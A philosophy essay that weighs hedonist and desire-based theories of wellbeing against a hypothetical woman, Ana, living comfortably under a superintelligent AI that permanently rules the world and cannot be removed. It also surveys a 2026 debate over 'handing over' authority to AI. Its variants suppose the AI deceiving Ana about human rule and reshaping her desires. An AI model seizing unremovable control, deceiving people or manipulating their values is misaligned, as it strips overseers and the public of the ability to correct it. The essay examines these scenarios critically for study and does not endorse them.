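# How rival theories of wellbeing judge a comfortable life without control

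## The question, and the life to be judged

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what it consists in. Some hold that only pleasure and pain count. Others say that a life goes well when people get what they want. Still others say that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whatever they want or feel. These views lead to much the same verdict on most ordinary lives, because people tend to want and enjoy friends, knowledge and success, but they lead to different verdicts on more unusual lives. Progress in artificial intelligence has given some practical interest to one such life, in which people are healthy, safe and comfortable under a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, that permanently runs the world.

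People who think comfort is what matters will say that a person living this way has lost little, while those who think people need to steer their own societies will say she has lost a great deal, and some would call survival of this kind nearly as bad as extinction. When everyone is picturing a different future, it is hard to tell how much of that disagreement is about wellbeing and how much is about politics or the behaviour of machines. So it helps to have everyone judge the same person and the same facts.

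### Ana

Ana is forty-four and lives in a port town with her husband and two daughters. She is healthy, and if she falls ill, she gets better treatment than any human doctor could give. Most mornings she works on a history of the town's shipyards. She sings in a choir on Thursdays and spends much of the summer sailing with friends she has had since school. Nobody tells her to do any of this, and she could stop tomorrow and take up something else.

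An AI that Ana did not choose governs her town and everywhere else. It makes the laws, allocates land and energy, and decides whether people will ever settle other planets. No human can overrule or remove it. It also does every task better than people, and could write the history of the shipyards in a few seconds with fewer mistakes. She knows all this. Her situation is the standard case in this report.

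Ana's comfort is, by stipulation, real and lasting. An actual AI ruler might turn cruel or break down, and that risk is a strong reason not to install one. But it does not help to decide between theories of wellbeing, since losing her health and safety would be bad for Ana on all of them. The theories differ on whether she has lost anything when the AI does everything its defenders hope for.

Three variants each change one feature of the standard case. In the deceived variant, Ana falsely believes that humans are still in charge, with a parliament passing the laws, and that her work matters, with scholars relying on her book. Her days may well feel better than in the standard case, since she doesn't know that humans have lost control and so can't regret it. Anyone who still thinks this life is worse for her must hold that her wellbeing depends on something besides how her life feels.

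In the shaped-wants variant, the AI has altered Ana's desires and values so that she is content. She no longer minds that people have lost control. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has formed or changed to fit the options a person has left. Here the ruling AI itself made Ana's preferences fit, and the question is whether contentment produced this way counts fully toward her wellbeing.

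In the chosen variant, humans, including Ana, knowingly and irrevocably handed control to the AI. Her days are the same as in the standard case, so any difference in the verdict has to come from the fact that people gave control away rather than finding it gone. The variant tests less than it may seem to. If Ana's younger daughter was born after the handover, she never agreed to it, and her position is almost the same as in the standard case.

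### What "good for Ana" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good in itself and not only as a means to something else. Much of the familiar case for self-government is instrumental. Rulers whom people can remove have a reason to treat them decently. In Ana's world the AI already treats people decently, so that part of the case doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether having a say is good for her in itself, or is closely connected to some other good that the AI cannot give her.

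Wellbeing is also distinct from moral value. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but the giver may or may not be better off. A braver woman than Ana might spend her life protesting against the AI, which could make her more admirable but her life worse for her.

The value of humanity as a whole is another separate matter. A person can believe that a civilisation run by humans is better than one run by a machine without believing that any particular human is better off in it. The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with an imaginary world that contains only a beautiful Vermeer. The painting may be good, but its beauty is not good *for* the painting. The philosopher G. E. Moore denied in 1903 that "good for me" adds anything to "good". If he was right, there is no separate question about whether Ana's life is good for her. The encyclopedia replies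 that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that "good" is the only notion needed for judgements of value.

Ana might also find her life pleasant but rather pointless. It is a further question whether this lack of meaning makes her life go worse for her or is a lack of some different kind. A theory that counts it as a loss of wellbeing needs to justify doing so.

A more recent sceptic, T. M. Scanlon, argued in 1998 that people seldom need the idea of wellbeing. Someone who listens to a singer because she enjoys it doesn't need to add that the enjoyment improves her life. That seems right in her case, but people do need some such idea when they have to choose between goods, such as a well-paid job and living near family and friends. Ana's situation is a trade of that sort on the largest scale.

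### Three families of theory

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, divided theories of wellbeing into three families in Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and this division has become standard. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain, understood as felt experience, make a life go better or worse. Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually fulfilled. If Ana wants humans to govern themselves, that desire is unfulfilled in the deceived variant, even if she is sure it is fulfilled. Objective-list theory holds that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them.

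A theory of wellbeing can list what is good for people and explain why those things are good for them, and these two jobs are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with hedonism. Someone could hold that pleasure is the only thing good for us, and that it is good because it fulfils our nature. This person accepts the hedonist's list but not the full hedonist's explanation, which is that pleasure is good simply because it is pleasant.

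For Ana, the explanation of why things are good for her can matter more than the list of those things. Two philosophers might agree that friendship is good for her, one because she wants friends and the other because friendship is good for any human being. Their reasons lead to different verdicts if the AI alters Ana so that she no longer cares for company. The first philosopher must then say that she no longer loses anything by being alone, while the second can say that the AI has deprived her of something good.

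Perfectionism holds that wellbeing consists in developing and using the capacities central to human nature. It may produce something very like an objective list, but it also explains the list, in a way that gives special weight to practical reason, the capacity to form aims, weigh them, plan and act on the plan. Two other theories do not fit easily into Parfit's scheme. The capability approach considers what people are really free to do and be as well as what they end up with, and value-fulfilment theory bases wellbeing on living up to and realizing what one values, which may differ from what one merely wants.

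### What kind of control has she lost?

"Losing control" can mean several things, and only some of them have happened to Ana. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) first distinguishes two senses of power. Power over a person is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways, and Bales is most interested in one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life.

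Power over people need not disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players consent to this and benefit from it. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without having to respond to them.

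Bales then separates two further losses, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. People are incapacitated when AI systems undermine their ability to get food and shelter, form social ties and make a decent daily life. Humanity is disenfranchised when humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Ana's world involves complete disenfranchisement, because only the AI runs humanity's course. It appears to involve very little incapacitation, because she runs her own days. But Bales also counts losing the power to construct a meaningful life as incapacitation, and the theories disagree about whether Ana still has that power when a machine does everything better.

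Ana also lacks non-domination, which is freedom in the sense that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with one's choices, even if that power is never used. The AI never stops her sailing or breaks up the choir, but it could do either at any time, and nothing would prevent it. Robert Sparrow, who compares people under a friendly AI to pets, argues that this unused power is itself something to avoid.

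It is unclear who loses when humanity is disenfranchised. On Bales's definition any human influence counts, even a lone dictator's, so a peasant under an emperor belonged to a species that still ran its own affairs, although he had no more say in them than Ana has. A voter in a large democracy has only a tiny say. If disenfranchisement is bad for Ana in particular, it can hardly be because she personally lost control of the world. The reason must be something else, perhaps her hopes for humanity or her standing among equals who decide things together.

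Bales mostly sets aside whether any of these conditions is bad for people. He also assumes that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, whereas Ana's ruler looks after its subjects well. Her case is therefore harder for anyone who thinks disempowerment is bad in itself, because they can't point to cruelty or neglect.

### The handover argument of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued in public about something close to Ana's world. They called it "handover", meaning that humanity entrusts its direction to a superintelligent AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (that its aims were the right ones), he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo thinks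 the result would be closer to a dystopia. She asks what democracy would mean there, what part the consent of most of humanity would play, and how people would remain useful to one another.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) declares that he does not consent. He sees every person and every group as a coalition of wills competing for control. He argues that nobody can trust a single force with authority over all of them, and that a permanent peace would mean permanent losers. He writes that the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves.

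On 25 November the dispute reached Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for the news site Axios, Madison Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI but had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Executives at Meta and OpenAI had meanwhile spoken in favour of keeping humans in control of the future.

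Amodei rejected the report the same day. According to Amanda Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Axios told Castro that it stood by its story. In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it often desirable to let AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but argued that the AI companies have no better plan than handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, read Amodei's own writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders as support for handover.

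Much of this dispute is about trust and legitimacy, which no theory of wellbeing can settle, but the parties also make assumptions about what is good for people. Supporters of handover point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the machine is plainly safer. This argument works for government if government is like a taxi, whose whole value to the passenger is a safe arrival. Alexander's preference requires only a weaker assumption about the value of choosing, that people lose less by not choosing their direction than they gain from a better one.

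The objectors also have theoretical commitments. Teslo's question about usefulness is strongest if being needed is itself part of a good life, rather than just a source of pleasant feelings that an AI could supply in other ways. Zhou's ideal of self-perfection is close to perfectionism. Amodei's statement that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security could be a claim about justice alone. If it is also a claim about welfare, a hedonist will ask how self-determination affects people's experience.

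### Two questions

Teslo reports a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big labs, who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of an AI. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, but it was much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. His remark raises two questions. What does Ana lose, compared with an equally comfortable life in a world that people still run? And how bad is that loss compared with extinction?

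Answering one question does not settle the other. The zero level is the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Someone in unending agony is below it, and for that person life is worse than no life at all. Ana could have lost most of what makes a human life good and still be well above zero. Being alive would then still be good for her, and death would take away whatever remained. People who consider her world about as bad as extinction may have something besides her welfare in mind, such as what humanity might otherwise have become. Theories of wellbeing apply to that larger loss only to the extent that it is also a loss for Ana or someone like her.

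## Hedonism: only felt losses count

A hedonist judges what Ana has lost by how her days feel, and most of them feel good. If the end of human control has not made them feel worse, then according to hedonism it has not made her worse off, however important it is in human history.

Few philosophers now accept hedonism. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp traces its decline to two objections: that it is a "philosophy of swine" which reduces all value to one thing, and that it would have people plug into a machine that supplies perfect illusions. Crisp thinks hedonism can survive both, as does Ben Bramble in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016).

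### Adding up a week

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that a pleasure is worth more to the person who feels it the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. He also considered how certain and how near the pleasure is, and whether more pleasure or pain is likely to follow. Those factors help people choose between actions, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, only intensity and duration have value in themselves. To find how an action affects one person, Bentham subtracted the total pain from the total pleasure. He didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision.

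The comparison below sets Ana's week beside that of a payroll clerk today. Each waking hour gets a score from −10 (agony) to +10 (bliss), with 0 for an hour that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. All the figures are invented.

| How the time goes | Clerk: hours × score | Ana: hours × score |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, or writing her history | 40 × 1 = 40 | 25 × 3 = 75 |
| Chores, errands and commuting | 22 × −1 = −22 | 5 × −1 = −5 |
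| Family and friends | 25 × 4 = 100 | 42 × 4 = 168 |
| Singing, sailing and other leisure | 21 × 3 = 63 | 37 × 3 = 111 |
| Worry (his about money, hers about human powerlessness) | 4 × −5 = −20 | 3 × −5 = −15 |
| Balance for 112 waking hours | 161 | 334 |

Ana comes out far ahead, but mostly because she has more free time and a more interesting occupation. To measure how much losing control harms her, a hedonist should compare her with an equally comfortable Ana in a world that people still run. This second Ana spends time with her friends during the three hours that the first Ana spends worrying, which adds 27 points. Scholars rely on her book, and knowing this raises the value of her writing from 3 points an hour to 4, which adds another 25. Her week is worth 386 points. Losing control therefore lowers the value of Ana's week in the standard case by 52 points, or about 13 per cent.

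In the deceived variant, she gets the full 386 points because she believes that humans are in charge and that scholars need her. Bentham's account of the pleasures of power fits this result. He wrote that they accompany the "persuasion" of being able to influence people through their hopes and fears, and a false persuasion can be just as pleasant as a true one. In a footnote, he added that no positive pains seem to correspond to these pleasures. People who lack or lose power feel only "pains of privation", the pain of going without. Most people have never had much power over others, so they have little to miss.

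The hedonist's verdict depends on the empirical claim that Ana does not suffer much from her powerlessness. If her powerlessness lowered each of her waking hours by a little over one and a half points, her week would be worse than the clerk's.

Ana's report that she feels fine would not quite settle this. Bramble argues that people can have unpleasant experiences without noticing them, and borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. A refrigerator whines for so long that its owner no longer hears it. When the noise stops, he notices the silence and his headache. If powerlessness makes Ana feel bad in this way, a hedonist has to subtract that feeling from her total wellbeing, even though she would never think to mention it.

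### Why control has no value of its own

Hedonists think only feelings count towards wellbeing, so they value control, achievement and knowledge only as means to better feelings. Knowing how diseases spread prevents a lot of misery, for example, and finishing a book brings pleasure.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* by asking readers to separate a person's "objective relations", such as knowing a truth or acting freely, from the consciousness that comes with them. He thought these relations were not ultimately desirable when considered alone. For Ana, this would mean imagining that humans govern themselves but that nobody ever feels any different as a result. Sidgwick expected careful readers to see nothing good in this self-government.

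G. E. Moore, in his chapter *Hedonism*, replied that this shows only that happiness is part of the ultimate good, when Sidgwick needed to show that it is the whole. Knowledge might be worthless without any consciousness and still make a happy life better. The same reply works against a more recent example in Crisp's *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, in which a woman writes a great novel out of a sense of aesthetic duty and enjoys neither the work nor the praise. Crisp doubts that her life is really good for her. Many people will share that doubt, but it supports only the claim that achievement does a person no good unless she enjoys it. Ana enjoys writing her history, so her achievement might benefit her in addition to the enjoyment.

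Bramble argues against this mixed view. Suppose fame benefits people only when they enjoy it, and a famous man loses his fame without finding out. The mixed view implies that the loss has harmed him without changing his experience. Bramble thinks this is impossible. If things could benefit or harm people without affecting their experience, he argues, they could also do so after death, since there would be no reason for death to make a difference. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson won enormous fame after they died, and their lives were still unfortunate. He concludes that nothing benefits people after they die, and therefore that things benefit the living only through their experience.

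The examples are weaker than they look. Van Gogh's life contained so much loneliness and illness that it could still have been unfortunate even if his later fame did him some good. Bramble admits this possibility in a footnote, but replies that he can't think of a principled reason why benefits after death should always be small. The argument is likely to persuade people who already feel that nothing can benefit the dead, but anyone who thinks it was good for Van Gogh that his paintings survived will reject it.

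Hedonists also have to explain why so many people value control and achievement for their own sake. Crisp answers that valuing them this way leads to more pleasure. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Someone who believes that achievement matters will work harder at it and will probably enjoy life more. Crisp suggests that cultural evolution spread such beliefs. Stone Age hunters who brought home more food would have won esteem and status, and those who showed initiative may have done so too. On this account, Ana's wish for humans to govern themselves is a habit of mind that served her ancestors well but is no longer much use.

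The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* says that arguments of this kind need evidence that people value achievement because of the pleasure it brings, and a reason to think that nothing else makes them value it. It adds that the good effects of a belief don't show whether the belief is true. A critic could also reverse the argument and say that people overrate pleasure because it tends to produce achievement. Crisp's argument lets hedonists explain why people are attached to self-rule, but it gives non-hedonists no reason to abandon that attachment.

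### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp also devised the best-known test of Bentham's sum, in a 1997 passage that appears in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice of two lives on Earth. It can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, succeed, be cheerful and popular, travel, enjoy field sports and die at seventy-seven. Or it can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of "floating very drunk in a warm bath". The oyster's life can last as long as the soul likes.

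On Bentham's measure, the oyster's life must become better than Haydn's if it goes on long enough. If Haydn's average hour is a thousand times as pleasant as the oyster's, the two lives are equally good when the oyster is 77,000 years old. Some hedonists accept this conclusion, as in the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster". Many other people say they would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

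Ana's comfortable life under an AI is much closer to Haydn's life, as Crisp describes it, than to the warm bath. She has music, friends, a boat and a long piece of work that absorbs her. She lacks his influence on the symphony and the honour of doing something nobody else could do as well. But Haydn had almost no political power either. He spent about thirty years in the service of a princely family. If his life seems enviable, a say in government can hardly be the reason, although he did live in a world that other humans ran.

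Hedonists who reject the oyster's life need to say what is wrong with its pleasures, and their answers may also affect how they judge Ana's. Bentham held that the parlour game push-pin is as good for people as poetry if it gives them as much pleasure. His pupil John Stuart Mill disagreed. He counted a pleasure's quality as well as its intensity and duration, and held that the pleasures of the mind are higher than those of the body. His test was to ask people who had experienced both kinds which they preferred.

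Most of Ana's pleasures would pass Mill's test for higher pleasures, since singing and writing history are pleasures of the mind. She may be missing the pleasures of taking part in government or of discovering something no one knew. If the AI took power when she was already an adult, she could compare her life before and after, and would be a competent judge of what it removed. Her grandchildren could not make that comparison, and after a few generations nobody would be left who had known both kinds of life. Mill's test could then no longer show whether the missing pleasures were among the higher ones.

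It is doubtful whether Mill's theory is still hedonism. He wrote that qualities such as nobility add to a pleasure's value. If nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, Bentham's sum already includes it. If it adds value without adding pleasantness, then something besides pleasantness is good for people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why Mill did not simply say so. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, defends Mill by comparing pleasure with wine, where a buyer can trade quality against quantity. Saunders thinks this reading is compatible with hedonism and can also answer the oyster objection. But if enough quantity can make up for low quality, it seems that a long enough oyster life would still be better than a human one, unless extra years eventually stop adding value. Hauskeller, in *No Philosophy for Swine*, concludes that Mill's distinction fails to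 answer the charge that provoked it.

Kraut (2024) offers a more direct solution. He replies to the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted that a long enough oyster life would be better than a human one. Kraut holds that enough distinctively human goods are better than any amount of an oyster's pleasures, and he finds the same idea of higher and lower orders of value in Plato and Aristotle. Ranking goods this way makes the choice of Haydn easy to explain, but it gives up the single scale on which Bentham measured everything.

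Bramble stays closer to Bentham. He argues that love, learning and art are more pleasurable than they appear. Their pleasures build up slowly, have no particular place in the body and keep people's attention on something else, so people notice only a small part of them. He also claims that a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. The oyster would then gain very little after its first few hours. Bramble accepts that a familiar pleasure, such as the scent of a favourite flower, can still be useful, because it refreshes people and keeps them going until something new comes along.

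This is still hedonism in one sense, since two people who felt the same pleasures and pains would be equally well off. But on this view, Ana's twentieth summer of sailing counts only for what is new in it, and never feeling a certain kind of pleasure is a serious loss. If nobody in her world can feel what it is like to win an election or to be the only person who can help, the figure of 13 per cent may be too low. But she has time to learn the cello and three languages, which the clerk does not.

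### Pleasure in what is true

The American philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that any common feeling makes both sunbathing on a quiet beach and drinking a cold beer on a hot day pleasures, since the two feel nothing alike. Crisp defends the older view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. Feldman instead defines pleasure as the attitude of being pleased that something is the case. The taste of salted peanuts is a pleasure if the person eating them is pleased to be having that sensation. Being pleased that a friend has recovered is also a pleasure, and it need not come with any feeling.

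On Feldman's theory, Ana may have lost more than Bentham would count. She might be displeased, in a settled and unemotional way, that humans have lost control, much as people disapprove of the government of a distant country. Bentham would leave this out because it doesn't hurt, whereas Feldman counts it against her. But if hedonism means that only felt pleasure and pain matter, a theory that counts attitudes without feeling isn't hedonism. Bramble rejects Feldman's theory because it allows a person's welfare to change while her experience stays the same.

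In Feldman's truth-adjusted version, pleasure is worth more when the thing that pleases someone is true. This helps with Feldman's retold example of a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact his wife is unfaithful, his children hate him and his colleagues despise him. Bramble replies that no family could keep up such a pretence for years without spoiling the man's experience in some way. This is plausible for families but less so for the deceived variant, in which Ana's husband and friends really love her and the AI has to fake only a parliament and some scholars she may never meet.

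Under the truth-adjusted theory, the deceived Ana is worse off than she would be if her beliefs were true. Whether she is also worse off than the Ana who knows the facts depends on how much of her pleasure comes from the false belief that scholars need her book. Suppose false pleasures count for nothing. If only the extra 25 points come from that belief, her score drops from 386 to 361, which is still above the 334 of the standard case. If all her pleasure in writing depends on it, she loses 100 points and ends at 286, below the standard case.

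This version fails Bramble's test for hedonism, because two women could take the same pleasure in the same things and still not be equally well off. Lin (2014) raises a further difficulty for adjusted theories, arguing that any theory of wellbeing must imply that feeling a pleasure is good for a person to some extent at the time she feels it. A theory that gave no value to false pleasures would imply that a happy morning at her desk is not good for the deceived Ana at all. Giving false pleasures a reduced value avoids this, but then the truth of her beliefs affects her welfare even when it makes no difference to how she feels, which Bentham and Sidgwick denied.

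## Desire theories: getting what one wants

If the truth of Ana's beliefs affects her welfare even when it makes no difference to how she feels, one simple explanation is that she wants them to be true. She wants scholars to rely on her book, rather than to feel as if they do. According to desire-satisfaction theory, she is better off if they do rely on it, even if she would feel the same either way.

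In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood explains that, on the usual version of the theory, a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired occurs, whether or not the person knows about it. So Ana can be worse off than she feels. Bentham's sum rated the deceived Ana's week as highly as if humans really were in charge, but a desire theorist will probably put her below the Ana of the standard case. Both women lack human self-government and useful work, but the deceived Ana presumably also has a frustrated desire not to be deceived. Parfit (1984) uses this desire as an example in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. If he strongly wants other people not to deceive him and they do, that is bad for him even if he never finds out.

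### Eight things Ana wants

Parfit describes a simple way to add up fulfilled and unfulfilled desires. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, and stronger desires get numbers further from zero. The list below applies this method to the standard case, with invented strengths from 1 to 10.

| What Ana wants | Strength | Does she get it? | About her life as a whole? | Score |
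|---|---|---|---|---|
| To bring up her daughters well | 10 | Yes | Yes | +10 |
| To share her life with her husband and old friends | 9 | Yes | Yes | +9 |
| To run her own life | 8 | Yes | Yes | +8 |
| To be needed for what she can do | 7 | No | Yes | −7 |
| That humans govern themselves | 6 | No | Yes | −6 |
| To write the shipyard history herself | 6 | Yes | No | +6 |
| To go sailing this summer | 4 | Yes | No | +4 |
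| To sing well this Thursday | 3 | Yes | No | +3 |

Her total is 27. In an equally comfortable world that people still ran, she would get all eight things and score 53. Losing control lowers her score by 26 points, or 49 per cent, compared with 13 per cent on the hedonist's sum. The loss is large partly because each of the two unmet desires subtracts points instead of adding them. Heathwood calls this way of scoring the Frustration View. If unmet desires counted as zero, she would lose 13 points.

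Two of the entries are open to dispute. Some desire theorists would leave out the wish for human self-government because it isn't about Ana's own life, and her loss would then be 14 points. The "yes" beside running her own life is generous. She decides how to spend her days, but if she wants nobody to be able to overrule her decisions, she doesn't get that, and her total falls to 11.

### Summed and global desires

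Parfit thinks it is a mistake to measure wellbeing by adding up all of a person's desires. Suppose he injects you with an addictive drug, and you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and he gives you all you will ever need. You would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than the cravings you satisfy every day. According to the summed theory, he has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people would surely refuse the injection.

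His solution is to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. These include the wish not to be an addict but not the morning cravings. For Ana, only the first five desires in the list count. She scores 14, against 40 in the world that people run, so losing control lowers her score by 65 per cent. If running her own life means that nobody can overrule her, her global score is −2. A negative score doesn't settle whether her life would be worse than no life at all.

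The choice between the two versions matters more than these figures suggest, because small desires recur. If the choir meets forty times a year and Ana wants to sing well each time, the other thirty-nine Thursdays add 117 points in either world. Losing control then lowers her summed total by only about 15 per cent, and nine good Thursdays are enough to make up for it. An AI could reduce the percentage further by giving her many small pleasures to look forward to. The global theory doesn't count the Thursdays. Defenders of the summed theory could avoid this result by giving more weight to desires that people hold for years, but Heathwood reports that desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters.

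Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends summing. He finds Parfit's definition of a global desire obscure. Even Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher wasn't a desire about his whole life, and Ana's wish to write her history is similarly borderline. He also doubts that the addict is badly off. Someone who strongly wants the dose and still wants it while getting it would surely enjoy it, and so would be much like someone who loves morning coffee. The global view also has difficulty with people who live from day to day and have no global desires, since their lives can still go well or badly.

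Another version, the global desire theory, requires no arithmetic. It says that the best life for Ana is the one she most wants to lead. She would presumably prefer a comfortable life in a world that people run to her own. It is less clear whether she would prefer her life to that of the payroll clerk, who has money worries but can vote. On this theory, whichever she prefers is better for her. Her overall judgement of her life could also be more favourable than the score of 14 out of 40. The working paper *Life Satisfaction Theories* argues that judging people's lives by how satisfied they are with them amounts to a global desire theory. If that is right, and Ana rates her life eight out of ten in a survey, the survey measures her welfare fairly directly.

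### Wanting to do it oneself

Wanting something to happen is different from wanting to bring it about. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can never hear from his children again. He wants their lives to go well, but he also wants to have been a successful parent. If an avalanche kills one of them, only the first desire is frustrated. If their lives go wrong because of the education he gave them, both desires are frustrated. An AI could satisfy the first desire by educating the children itself, but this would not satisfy the second, because he would not have brought about their success.

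In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a "result machine" that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He finds such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. Ana's ruler resembles a result machine for politics. If she would have campaigned for clean rivers and fair courts, she now has both without campaigning.

Ana can still do many things herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* points out that a helicopter can already take people to the top of a mountain, but everyone knows this is cheating. Ana wants to write the history herself, much as a climber wants to climb the mountain. She gets what she wants when she finishes it, even though the AI could have written it for her.

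If Ana wants her work to make a practical difference, she can't get what she wants. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. An AI ruler that does every task better than people do creates this condition just by being available. It could refuse to write about the shipyards so that the town had to wait for Ana to do it, but the town would then depend on her only because the AI had arranged it.

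Even Ana's strongest desire, to bring up her daughters well, may go unmet. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another review of Bostrom's book, describes a child who would be better off with an AI nanny than with its parents. A nanny much better than Ana would help satisfy her desire if she only wants her daughters to turn out well, but could frustrate it if she wants them to turn out well because of her. Counting the desire as unmet would lower her summed score to 7 and her global score to −6. But her daughters love her and would miss her, and that may be most of what she means by bringing them up well.

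### Which desires count

Desire theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels the trip, it snows anyway, and the snow does her no good. Likewise, if Ana wanted human control only as a protection against cruelty, leaving that desire unfulfilled would not make her worse off.

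People can also want things out of ignorance, as when someone wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing they have become allergic to cherries. The standard remedy is to count what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. The effect on Ana's score is unclear, because vividly appreciating what human governments have done might weaken her wish for people to govern themselves, while a year in elected office might strengthen it.

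The remedy matters more for her grandchildren. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. Ana's grandchildren could likewise be indifferent to self-government because they have never known it. If they would want it once they were informed, they seem to be missing something.

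But the philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that although he might love caviar after training his palate, giving it to him now would do him no good. Self-government might likewise do little for people who haven't learned to want it. Some theorists therefore ask what a fully informed Ana would want for her actual self. Such an adviser might well tell a grandchild not to acquire a taste for power she can never have.

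Heathwood prefers to count actual desires. He says eating the pie is good in itself for the person who wants it, but bad overall because the illness it causes frustrates many later desires.

Desires also change. Someone might want for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then dread it as the day approaches. Most people would say he needn't go, which suggests that past desires don't count. If so, an ambition to sit in parliament that Ana gave up at thirty does not make her worse off now. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adopts a stricter rule, under which Ana benefits only while she has a desire, it is fulfilled and she is aware of this. If unmet desires also need awareness before they can harm her, the deceived Ana gets zero for the two desires she wrongly thinks fulfilled. She scores 40, above the standard case but below the 53 she would get if her beliefs were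 true. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that a simple requirement that desire and fulfilment coincide gives the wrong value to passing whims and long-standing wishes.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes a different restriction. Only desires involving genuine attraction affect welfare, and the strength of the attraction determines how much they count. He borrows a case from Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk in the country but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling wanted to make the visit in the sense that he chose it freely, but in another sense he didn't want to, because it had no appeal for him. Ana might sign every petition for human rule out of duty, with as little enthusiasm as Gosling felt. If the strength of her attraction to human self-government is 2 instead of 6, she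 loses 18 points instead of 26. Heathwood doesn't exclude ideals, so if she truly cares about people governing themselves, the failure of that hope can make her life worse.

He adds that people find it hard to feel strongly about remote possibilities. A museum visitor would give almost anything not to be eaten by a dinosaur, but she feels little about it because she knows it won't happen. Ana knows that humans will never regain control, and over the years this may weaken her desire and so reduce her loss. But it may not, since some people long for a dead husband or wife for the rest of their lives.

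### A matter of temperament

Suppose Ana's husband wants the same things she does, except that he has never cared who governs or whether anyone needs his skills. He scores 40 on the summed version and 27 on the global one, whether humans or the AI run the world. Ana has lost 26 points and he has lost none, although they live in the same house under the same ruler.

Many people will think that powerlessness is a serious harm whether or not someone minds it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, which it defines as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life without external control. It notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that some slaves were happy. It is hard to see why the husband's indifference should excuse the AI if a slave's contentment doesn't excuse slavery.

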